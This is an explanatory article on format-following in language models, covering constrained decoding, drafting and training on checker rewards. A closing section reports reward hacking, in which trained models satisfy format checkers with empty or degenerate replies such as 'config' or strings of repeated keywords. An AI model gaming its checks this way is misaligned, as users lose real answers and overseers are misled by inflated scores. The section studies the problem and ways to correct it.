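**No room to reason.** A lack of room to reason is a poor explanation for the calendar errors, because the duration was in the request and the unmasked model copied it correctly without reasoning. It fits other tasks better. Ray also tested four small models on short puzzles with several schemas. When the schema had only an answer field, 26.8% of replies were correct and valid. Adding a rationale field raised this to 36.5%, and letting the model solve the problem before formatting the answer raised it to 40.7%.

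A reasoning field isn't always enough. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a masked JSON object and 71.0% when it reasoned in plain text first. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the scores were 88.9% and 92.8%. Some models evidently reason much worse in a JSON field than in plain text, and a mask that forces the whole reply into JSON prevents them from reasoning in plain text first.

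### Reasoning first, constraining afterwards

The obvious remedy is to let the model work in prose and mask only the final object. Reddy and colleagues call their version *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*. It has two steps:

1. The model answers the prompt freely, with no mask. This reply is the draft.
2. The model receives the prompt and the draft together and writes the JSON object under the mask.

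In one of the paper's examples, the model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return an object with a single `answer` field. Under ordinary masking, it returned 27, the result of only the first step, dividing 81 by 3. After a draft, it returned the correct answer, 14.

| Model | GSM8K, masked | GSM8K, draft then mask | Harder maths, masked | Harder maths, draft then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
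| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

The draft helps all three models, and the 1B model's score on GSM8K more than doubles. But the draft doesn't fully close the gap on the harder problems, where Qwen2.5-7B's free replies contained the right answer 71% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to feasible mass. They argue that once the context contains the answer, a bracket becomes a likely next token, so the mask distorts the output less. But a draft also lets the model reason before it formats its answer, and that probably matters more. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar two-step method on the last-letter task and ran the second step with and without a mask on the same drafts. Llama 3 8B scored 71.3% with the mask and 68.7% without it. Most of the improvement over 2.0% therefore came from reasoning outside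 JSON.

Using two steps takes more time and nearly twice as many tokens, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A smaller model can do the second step, since that step is mostly copying. Reddy and colleagues reached about 91% on GSM8K with a 7B model for the draft and a 1.5B model for the object, compared with 86% for a single masked 14B model.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a one-step method that uses less compute. Its results are in the last column of their GSM8K table. The model reasons freely, and when it is about to end its reply, the engine switches on the mask and makes it write the object. This added fewer than 15 tokens. The software then passes on only the part written under the mask.

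Chavan suggests that drafting could restore the missing email call, but Qwen3-0.6B also left the call out when it had no mask, so its draft might well leave it out too.

### When to use a mask

The supplier should first put the schema in the prompt, run its test emails without a mask and remove any text around the object. What it does next depends on the failures that remain:

- If almost every order is correct, a mask is optional. It protects against the rare broken bracket.
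- If the failures are missing fields, wrong types or values outside a short list, turn on XGrammar or llguidance. Keep the schema in the prompt, list the fields in the order the model already uses, and set a generous token limit.
- If the email takes some working out, such as "the same as last month, but twice the paper", let the model reason in prose and mask only the final object.
- If the orders are valid but have wrong quantities or prices, a mask won't help. A better prompt, a stronger model or further training might.

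Before going live, the supplier should run the same emails with and without the mask and count the orders in each run that have every value right. If the mask lowers that count, the supplier should leave it off, even if it brings schema validity to 100%.

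## Training a small model to follow formats

Unlike prompts, retries and masks, training changes the model's weights, which makes acceptable replies more likely before other software checks or constrains them. It can also help with constraints that a grammar handles badly, such as ending a letter naturally within 80 words.

A checker makes it easy to collect good training examples, which are usually hard to get. If a model writes several replies to the same prompt, the checker sorts them into passes and failures in a fraction of a second. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use the passes as examples, direct preference optimization (DPO) can use pairs of a pass and a failure, and reinforcement learning can use the pass-or-fail result as a score.

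### The VFF training loop

Wang and colleagues trained three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way, with 10,000 VFF prompts for each number of constraints. Their loop has five steps:

1. The model writes four replies to each prompt.
2. The checker runs every constraint's function on each reply. A reply that meets all the constraints becomes a preferred reply, *y*_w, and any other becomes a rejected one, *y*_l.
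3. SFT trains the model on the preferred replies.
4. DPO trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply.
5. The trained model starts again at step 1, first with two constraints per prompt and then with three.

The SFT step minimizes this loss, averaged over the training examples:

L_SFT = −log π(*y*_w | *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, and π(*y*_w | *x*) is the probability the model gives the whole preferred reply, which is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the loss. An opening bracket adds 1.61 if the model gives it a probability of 20%, but only 0.22 if the probability is 80%.

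The DPO loss compares the two replies:

L_DPO = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*_w | *x*)/π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)) − log(π(*y*_l | *x*)/π_ref(*y*_l | *x*))])

π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, which Wang and colleagues made after the SFT step. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. β, which they set to 0.1, determines how far the model must move away from the frozen copy before the loss becomes small. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

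In the first round, the model produced 7,775 passing replies but only 1,040 pairs, presumably because a pair needs a pass and a failure on the same prompt. Training took at most an hour on Nvidia's A6000 workstation cards. It was this fast because the team used *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The loop needs no outside model, so a business could run it on real customer emails without sending them anywhere.

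Wang and colleagues started with single constraints because small models rarely satisfy three at once. Before training, LLaMA-3-8B passed 15.8% of the three-constraint prompts. Four independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one pass on half of the prompts, and fewer in practice because failures cluster on the hard ones. The first round of training raised the rate to 30%, and four independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one pass on 76% of the prompts. This is a good argument for adding constraints gradually, but Wang and colleagues report no run that started with three, so the benefit is unmeasured.

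### What the loop achieved

The table shows each model's scores before and after training. The IFEval column gives prompt-level accuracy under strict scoring, and GPT-4 judged the InfoBench replies.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | IFEval | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.4% → 85.6% | 31.9% → 59.7% | 15.8% → 38.4% | 68.2% → 68.5% | 83.1% → 78.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.2% → 61.9% | 22.8% → 32.7% | 9.5% → 16.0% | 40.9% → 37.5% | 72.8% → 70.5% |
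| LLaMA-2-7B | 50.9% → 57.6% | 22.0% → 27.7% | 9.3% → 13.3% | 31.4% → 40.5% | 13.0% → 69.6% |

LLaMA-3-8B improved the most and overtook GPT-4-turbo, which passed 35.3% of the three-constraint prompts, but it evidently learned the individual constraints better than it learned to combine them. If it met each constraint independently at its new rate for single constraints, it would pass 63% of the three-constraint prompts. Conflicting constraints probably explain part of why it passed fewer, but even if one prompt in four were impossible, the expected pass rate would be 47%.

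VFF's test prompts use the same 60 or so constraint types as its training prompts. On IFEval, which has its own list of constraint types, LLaMA-3-8B gained 0.3 points, or one or two prompts out of 541. Mistral-7B lost 3.4 points, which could be chance, and only LLaMA-2-7B clearly improved.

Two of the models also scored lower on InfoBench after training. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on formats slightly harmed general instruction following, but they point out that the test has only about 500 samples and a fallible judge. LLaMA-2-7B's huge gain is hard to believe, because the 13B version scored 78% without this training. Something probably went wrong when the team tested the untrained 7B version.

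The next table compares the training methods by LLaMA-3-8B's pass rate on three-constraint prompts after each round. The untrained model scored 16.7% in the same run.

| Round | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | 15.2% | 20.3% | 30.0% |
| Two constraints | 29.4% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| Three constraints | 32.3% | 18.0% | 38.4% |

In the first round, neither method helped much alone, but together they added 13 points. This was more than half of the total gain at three constraints, and it came from prompts with only one constraint. DPO alone got worse with each further round. One possible reason is that its loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so it can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's likelihood falls more. The later SFT-only figures are harder to interpret because the paper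 doesn't specify whether those runs continued from the SFT-only model or from the one also trained with DPO.

### Using the verdict as a reward

SFT and DPO learn from a stored batch of replies, which goes out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) draws new replies from the current model at every step. For format constraints, the usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which judges each reply against other replies to the same prompt. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, give the formula for the *advantage* of reply *i*:

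A_i = (*r*_i − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*_i is the reward for that reply, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Training makes a reply's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that network.

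Suppose the supplier's model writes 16 replies to one order email, and 4 pass the checker. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.68 and −0.56.) If 12 of the 16 had passed, each pass would get +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so each reply with the rarer result always has the larger effect.

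If all 16 replies fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that email. A model that passes a prompt 1% of the time will fail all 16 tries 85% of the time, so GRPO is a poor way to teach a format that the model almost never produces.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters. They ran SFT first, partly so that later stages would have some successes to reinforce. For the instruction-following stage, they dropped prompts that their model already passed more than 80% of the time and prompts that a stronger model couldn't pass in four attempts.

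Partial credit also helps. Suppose none of 16 letters meets all three of its constraints, but four letters meet two and twelve meet one. If only a perfect letter earns a reward, all the advantages are zero. If each constraint earns a third of a point, the four better letters get +1.73 and the others −0.58. The order example gave the same values, even though the rewards here differ by only a third of a point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size.

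That rescaling is risky when the reward contains errors. If a faulty reply is the only one of 16 to pass, its advantage is +3.87, the largest possible for a group of that size. Chang and colleagues tested the effect in a web-search stage, where a judge model assigned the rewards. The version without the division scored higher on held-out questions in every matched comparison. A checker bug that would only distort the score in a benchmark run can teach the model to produce faulty replies in training, so the checker needs more careful testing before training.

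### Gains from RLVR on format constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues applied GRPO to format constraints and called the method IF-RLVR. They took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and added constraints from IFEval's 25 types and from the 29 training types that appear in neither benchmark. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

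| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4% | – | 46.6% |

The paper's introduction describes the Tülu result as a rise from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. According to its tables, both starting scores are from the finished Tülu 3 model, which had already had some reinforcement learning, and the 45.9% is from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table above compares the same model before and after training.

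Among the familiar IFEval constraints, Tülu improved most on length, from 68.6% to 89.3%. Its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, but the quality of its replies declined more, as covered in the next section.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* also reports a gain on IFBench. It trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B DPO on the 95,373 training prompts released with IFBench. The average IFBench score of these five setups rose from 27.0% to 44.9%.

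### The choices that made a difference

**More constraints per prompt.** Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither benchmark uses more than three. Pyatkin and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that harder prompts still produce a mix of better and worse replies, and therefore useful advantages, after the model has mastered the easy ones.

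A model trained on one range of numbers did worse on another, as described in the section on measurement. Training on a wider range that included the test values did as well as training on exactly the test range, and often better. If a letter has an 80-word limit today, it makes sense to train with limits from perhaps 40 to 200 words, so that a later change to 100 doesn't require retraining.

Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or simple formats hardly changed it. Models may learn simple formats from related constraints, or may already be able to follow them, but length seems to need direct training.

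The researchers also trained models on conversations in which the user gets an answer, then asks for it again with an added constraint. Training on a mix of these conversations and ordinary prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on ordinary IFBench prompts from 45.9% to 54.8%. Its score on the rewriting version of the test stayed about the same, at 72.9%. This mix should suit a supplier that sends failed replies back to the model with an error message, although the researchers did not test error messages.

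**GRPO or DPO.** Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts with the same checkers.

| Method and starting model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, after Tülu's SFT stage | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| GRPO, after Tülu's SFT stage | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| DPO, after Tülu's DPO stage | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| GRPO, after Tülu's DPO stage | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO's lead of 9 to 10 points on IFEval is solid, but its lead on IFBench is small enough to be chance with 300 prompts. The DPO examples came from five models other than the one being trained, so the experiment doesn't test VFF's loop, in which DPO used the model's own replies. Those five models also tended to pass the same easy prompts and fail the same hard ones, which made pairs difficult to find. The best IFBench score here is 14 points below the 44.6% in the earlier table, so other training details must matter at least as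 much as the choice of algorithm.

Starting from a *base model*, which only continues text, instead of a model that has already learned to answer questions, raised IFBench scores by 2 to 10 points in all three families but lowered IFEval scores. The base models reasoned before they replied, which may explain much of the difference. The resulting model is also less capable at other tasks. After training, the Qwen2.5 base model answered only 15.3% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 83.2% for the trained Tülu model. A model that has already learned to answer questions is therefore a better starting point for a usable assistant.

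### How much carries over to new constraints

Both VFF and IF-RLVR produced large gains on the constraint types they trained on. On other types, VFF's loop changed IFEval scores by −3 to +9 points, while IF-RLVR added 15 to 28 points on IFBench. The number of constraint types can't explain the difference, since it was similar for both (about 60 for VFF and 54 for IF-RLVR). IF-RLVR used more prompts, more constraints per prompt, a different algorithm and far more computing time, and no experiment varies these one at a time.

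IFBench's test constraints are new, but some are related to the training constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the training constraints to cover basic skills that models lacked, such as copying from the prompt, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests the same skills. A 19-point gain on IFBench is good evidence that practice on one counting task helps with another, but weaker evidence that training helps with constraints that require unrelated skills.

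The gains are mostly limited to constraints that a program can check. The same reward-hacking study also tested the five setups trained on IFBench's prompts on three tests in which a judge model checks replies against a list of requirements, including ones about meaning and usefulness. The models trained with IF-RLVR scored higher than their untrained versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's share of fully correct replies on AdvancedIF fell from 18.1% to 12.4% after training. On another of the tests, its score for format stayed at about 50%, while its score for word-related requirements fell from 57.5% to 49.7%.

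### Constraints that code can only partly check

When code can't check every requirement in a prompt, a judge model can supply the rest of the reward, an approach several recent recipes try.

Dash and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when a judge model, rather than code, checks its replies during training. They trained Command R7B, a 7B model, on prompts with constraints that code could check, but withheld the code. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions, and an open-weight judge model answered them for every reply. The reward was the share of "yes" answers. After 500 steps, IFEval accuracy had risen from 73.9% to 85.0% with a 120B judge and to 84.2% with a 20B judge. It reached 88.9% when the reward came from the code checkers instead.

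Shorter runs of 200 steps separated the effect of the checklist from that of the judge:

| Who wrote the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Nobody: the prompt's true constraints | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training with code checks reached 87.2% in the same number of steps. With a perfect checklist, training with the 120B judge scored less than a point lower, so most of that judge's shortfall came from checklists that omitted or garbled a requirement. Generated checklists are therefore worth reading before training. Checklists helped the 20B judge more. Models trained with it reached 84.2% when it graded each item separately and 80.8% when it gave a single verdict per reply. With the 120B judge, the two approaches were about equal.

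Training a small model on its own judgments alone can make it worse at following formats. When Command R7B scored its own replies during training, its IFEval accuracy dropped to 55.1% after 400 steps, which fits a judge learning to answer "yes" to everything. Labelled examples and a penalty for approving failed replies prevented the drop, but the best run with these changes reached only 77.0% after 100 steps.

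Where code can check part of a prompt, it should. Weng and colleagues use the reward

R = (*s*_r + *s*_c + α*s*_g) / (2 + α)

where *s*_r is a rubric score from a judge, *s*_c is the share of code checks passed, *s*_g is the judge's overall impression, and α is the weight of that impression. All three scores run from 0 to 1. They trained a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model several times and changed only the reward. With the rubric and overall impression, its IFEval accuracy rose from 57.1% to 65.7%. Adding the code checks raised it to 69.2%, and took IFBench from 19.3% to 21.3%. A writing benchmark improved slightly too, so the code checks didn't come at the expense of the prose.

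VerIF-8B also learned from a mixture of code checks and a judge's verdicts. According to *SEIF* (2026), the judge was a 32B reasoning model and the training set had about 22,000 examples.

Hong and colleagues train on the two kinds of constraint in separate stages. They first use preference training for constraints such as an encouraging tone. To make the rejected replies, they remove or reverse one of these constraints in a prompt and have a model answer the altered prompt. They then use GRPO for the remaining constraints, which are checked by code. Their dataset has about 31,000 prompts with an average of 7.8 constraints each. A language model wrote the checkers, and 96.3% of about 1,000 were accurate. At that rate, a prompt with four generated checkers has a 14% chance of including a faulty one, and GRPO would train the model to satisfy it. Hong and colleagues report gains on all three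 of their benchmarks for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an 8B Tülu 3 model.

Training does little to fix a formatting fault that the reward can't detect. For *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to write well-organized Markdown. Their structure reward compared a summary of the reply with a summary of a reference document, and neither summary would reveal a broken table. Qwen3-8B's structure score was 0.970 before training and 0.971 after. The researchers suggest using programs that check for unclosed code fences and uneven table columns.

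Larger open projects now make this training one of several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order, for its Instruct model. In the 106B Amazon project, the instruction-following stage used 14,000 prompts with generated checkers and 13,000 conversations in which a judge checked some of the requirements. A reply earned a reward only if it met every requirement. Over 90 steps, the model's score rose from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench and from 45.5% to 62.9% on AdvancedIF. Unlike the models in the 14-of-45 result, this one improved on requirements that need a judge, probably because its training included them. Its size may also have helped, so a small model might gain less from the same data.

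After SFT on nine million public examples, and before any reinforcement learning, the project's model scored 57.8% on IFBench. The official release built on the same base model scored 33.6%.

### When to train

Most people can best benefit from this training by downloading a model that has already had it. IBM's Granite 4.2 8B, for example, scores far higher on IFBench than any model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained in 2025. The supplier should test two or three recent models on its own emails before it considers training one.

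Training would do little to improve the structure of the order JSON, because a schema in the prompt and a mask already produce the right fields and types. They need only small changes if the supplier adds a field next month, and they also work with whatever model the supplier uses next year. The training loop has to be repeated after any large change to the format and for each new model.

The letters to customers are a better candidate for training, because a mask handles their word limit badly and retries take time. The supplier can check beforehand whether the training loop would produce usable data by running 50 prompts ten times each, the same test that shows whether retries will work. Prompts that sometimes produce a passing letter can supply both examples and pairs of passing and failing letters. If most of the prompts never produce one, the model first needs a better prompt or some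 letters written by people or a stronger model.

Valid orders with wrong quantities are also worth training on if the supplier has the correct quantities to compare them with. Its archive has these, in years of old emails and the orders staff entered from them. With a function that compares the model's output with the stored order, the supplier could use the archive to train the model on content as well as format. Someone would have to remove the orders that customers later changed by phone, or the model would learn to invent changes.

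The approach that needs the fewest resources is SFT with LoRA on the model's own passing replies, followed by DPO if the pass rate is still too low. GRPO makes sense only after that because it needs more hardware and supervision, but it may do less damage to other skills. Dash and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's replies lowered Command R7B's score on a mathematics test from 87.6% to 83.6%, while reinforcement learning with the 20B judge raised it to 89.6%.

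Whichever method the supplier uses, it should keep its 300 test emails out of the training data. After training, it should retest the model on every other job the model does, because a model that has learned to answer every email with a bare JSON object may do the same when a customer only wants to know the opening hours.

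## When a model passes the check without answering the request

One IFBench prompt asked for an explanation and required the reply to include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model, replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker counted five numbers and gave the reply full marks. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave the model the same request without the constraint, and it wrote a proper explanation. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the five-number reply 2.00.

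The office supplier's checks would let similar replies through. A letter that reads "Order 4417. The Orders Team" meets all three constraints (the word limit, the order number and the closing line) but doesn't mention the late staplers. The checker for live orders accepts an object with one item, a quantity of 1, a price of 0 and every text field empty.

These replies differ from valid JSON with a wrong price, which still reflects an attempt to read the email. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

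### High scores and poor answers

Yoon and colleagues ran a set of leading models on IFBench and had the three judges rate how well each reply answered the request. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. To check whether this was only because some developers are better at formats and others at writing, they also compared each model's answers with and without the added constraint. All the models in this comparison answered well without the constraint and worse with it, and those with the highest constraint scores dropped the most. A general lack of ability can't explain that pattern, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause.

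Published IFBench scores, including those in the earlier comparison of small and large models, measure only whether responses meet the constraints. A buyer who picks the model with the highest score may get one that meets more constraints by giving worse answers.

### What training on the checker does

Training experiments give better evidence of a cause, because they compare the same model before and after. Yoon and colleagues trained five Qwen3 and Tülu 3 setups with IF-RLVR. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10, with a drop in all five setups.

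Some of that decline might be unavoidable when a model obeys a difficult constraint. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model had already passed. One of these asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and got 7 out of 10 for quality. After training, it replied with only the word "config", which also passed but got 1. The constraint can't have forced that answer, since the model had already met it with a much better one.

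The damage was worst for constraints on words, where the untrained models had struggled most and the trained ones wrote much shorter replies. Short replies satisfy a rule against repetition more easily because they contain fewer words that could break it. GRPO strongly reinforces such a reply if it is one of the few in its group to pass.

Other constraints reward long, meaningless responses. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example prompt about the best price for a flower shop's plants. It requires at least 972 words, four keywords, the word "interview" at least five times and six highlighted passages. Their overtrained model kept repeating "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold without addressing the question about plants. *Tulu 3* (2024) had already reported that RLVR on prompts with constraints could produce output with no meaningful content.

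The harm also shows up in replies to ordinary requests. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's replies to general requests with those of a reference model. After IF-RLVR, the 8B Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

A released model can have this fault before its users do any training of their own. The developers of Olmo 3 released versions from before and after the reinforcement learning stage, which included format constraints among other tasks. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs, and in each the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a model that a company team was preparing for its own staff. One prompt required an acrostic of "EXAMPLE" and asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five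 does. The model wrote the seven letters on seven lines and stopped. During that training run, the average reward rose while the average reply became much shorter, which is a useful warning sign.

### The missing half of the reward

Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability, helps explain what the checker leaves out. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the reply. Yoon and colleagues write the probability of a reply, given both the request and the constraints, as

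p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*) / p(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which reply is best. The first factor, p(*c* | *y*, *x*), is the probability that the reply meets the constraints, and the checker stands in for it. The second, p(*y* | *x*), is the probability of the reply given the request alone. IF-RLVR rewards only the first factor, so "Config" gets full reward even though it is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

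The researchers estimate the second factor with a frozen copy of the model from before training. They give it the request without the constraints and average the log-probabilities it assigns to the reply's tokens. An average of −1.25 corresponds to a typical probability of about 29% per token, and −5.05 to about 0.6%.

The formula uses the total over all tokens, so taking the average is a practical choice that doesn't follow from it. A full answer of 150 tokens averaging −1.25 totals about −188, while an empty one of 30 tokens averaging −5.05 totals about −152, so the formula would rank the empty one higher. Bayes' rule is a good guide to what is missing, but it doesn't prove that this measure is the right replacement.

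### Adding a preference reward

A *reward model* is a model trained on comparisons between replies to give each new reply a score for general quality. Pyatkin and colleagues combined one with the checker as follows:

- If the reply earns a checker reward *V* above 0 and its quality score is above 7, the final reward is *V* + 1.
- If *V* is above 0 and the quality score is 7 or lower, the final reward is *V* − 0.5.
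- If *V* is 0, the final reward is 0.

The value 7 was chosen because it was about the average score over a large set of replies. With one constraint and *V* = 1 for a pass, a good letter gets 2, "Order 4417. The Orders Team" gets 0.5, and a letter that breaks the constraint gets 0.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
| Checker reward only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
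| Checker and preference reward | 86.1% | about 30% | 31.6 |

The combination restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score. The paper describes the loss in instruction following as slight, which understates a 15-point drop on IFBench that erased about three-quarters of the original gain. The new reward may not be responsible for the whole drop, because the two training runs also had different settings.

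The formula may explain part of the loss. Suppose a prompt has three constraints and *V* is the share of them that the reply meets. A good answer that meets only one scores 1.33, while a thin answer that meets all three scores 0.5. Training would favor the good answer even though it fails the full check.

A fixed threshold of 7 also doesn't account for how difficult the prompt is. Even an excellent acrostic about allergies may read worse than an ordinary paragraph. Tsymboi and colleagues keep the formula but set each prompt's threshold to the average quality score of eight replies from a much larger Qwen model. The larger model is given the same constraint, so the comparison is fairer. This raised the share of single constraints that an 8B model met on a Russian version of IFEval from 76.5% to 80.2%. After this training, the team's 32B model rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on a public test of general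 answers but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on a test built from the company's own traffic.

A stricter remedy gives no reward unless a judge model classifies the reply as fulfilling the request. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls this step IntentCheck. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.7% on IFEval after training with it. A run without it scored 90.0% but had a high rate of hacked replies, so the higher score is weak evidence of better instruction following.

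### Rewarding a likelihood band

Yoon and colleagues' method, *CALIF*, needs neither a reward model nor a judge. Before training starts, the model writes two replies to every prompt, one with the constraints and one without. A frozen copy of the model then scores both as answers to the request alone. The constrained reply's score sets the lower bound of a band, and the unconstrained reply's score sets the upper bound.

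During training, each new reply falls into one of three cases:

- Below the band, it keeps the checker's reward. The answer may be worse than what the model wrote before training, so it gets no bonus.
- Inside the band, it gets the checker's reward plus 0.1, as long as that reward is above 0.
- Above the band, it gets 0, even if it meets every constraint.

One of the paper's test prompts asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Three scores in the next table come from that example. The upper bound of −0.60 and the repetitive reply are invented for illustration, and all the replies are assumed to pass the emoji check.

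| Reply | Average log-probability | Position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, one of which only says that every sentence ends with an emoji | −5.05 | below | 1.0 |
| The untrained model's explanation | −1.25 | lower bound | 1.1 |
| A fuller explanation | −0.84 | inside | 1.1 |
| The same sentence 40 times | −0.30 | above | 0 |

The upper bound is there because an answer can be very likely just because it repeats itself. After a sentence has occurred ten times, the model gives a high probability to an eleventh. To test whether this matters, the researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus that kept growing with likelihood, and with each of the two bounds removed.

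| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met | Quality | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

The growing bonus produced long, repetitive replies and the worst quality in the table. Without the lower bound, the model went back to very short replies. Both bounds are therefore necessary, at least for this 1.7B model.

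GRPO's rescaling probably explains why a bonus as small as 0.1 works alongside a reward of 1. When every reply to a prompt passes and only some earn the bonus, a bonus of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.1. This fits the finding that CALIF preserved quality at every bonus tested, from 0.001 to 1.

Across all five setups, CALIF raised the share of prompts with every constraint met from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.6. That gain is less than half the 18-point gain from the checker alone. Some of the difference came from replies like "config", which are no loss because they don't answer the request. But CALIF may also fail to reward good replies. The untrained models failed most prompts, so the lower bound usually comes from a reply that broke the constraint and reads like an ordinary answer. A good reply that obeys an odd constraint, such as starting each list item with "!?!?",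 will be less likely as an answer to the request alone, so it may not receive the bonus.

Keeping the model closer to its original version is simpler but didn't work as well. A stronger penalty for drifting from the frozen copy restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98, but the model then met the constraints on only 23.0% of prompts, barely more than before training.

A judge's score can replace the likelihood band. For Tülu 3 8B, training with a bonus based on a 30B judge's scores resulted in a quality score of 5.43 and 26.9% of constraints met, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% for CALIF. Some of the judge's advantage on quality comes from using the same rating prompt for both the training bonus and the final score.

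### How much quality really falls

All the quality scores so far come from judge models, which make mistakes. The rating prompt also covers depth and creativity, so a judge may mark down a short answer that a customer would be happy with. The exact size of the drop, 1.5 points on average, therefore deserves little weight. Guo and colleagues showed without a judge that some replies are empty. They gave models prompts that encourage cheating and used code to search the replies for signs of it, such as a copied "title" placeholder, dummy list items or trivial repetition. At its worst, a 7B model trained only on checker scripts produced such patterns on 66% of these prompts. In one example, the model had to say whether a review of a closed restaurant was positive or negative. It answered "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY".

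A more serious objection is that some constraints leave little room for a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues, who admit that their constraints may sometimes seem contrived, give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Nobody could write the best summary under that rule, so a weaker answer isn't a sign of hacking. Prompts like this must cause part of the quality drop among leading models. But tight constraints can't account for "No. 0 1 2 3 4", since an explanation can easily contain five numbers, or for the decline on prompts that the untrained models had already passed.

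The objection does suggest that ordinary office formats are less likely than IFBench's puzzle-like constraints to make a model pass the check without answering the request. For example, an 80-word limit leaves enough room for an apology and a new delivery date.

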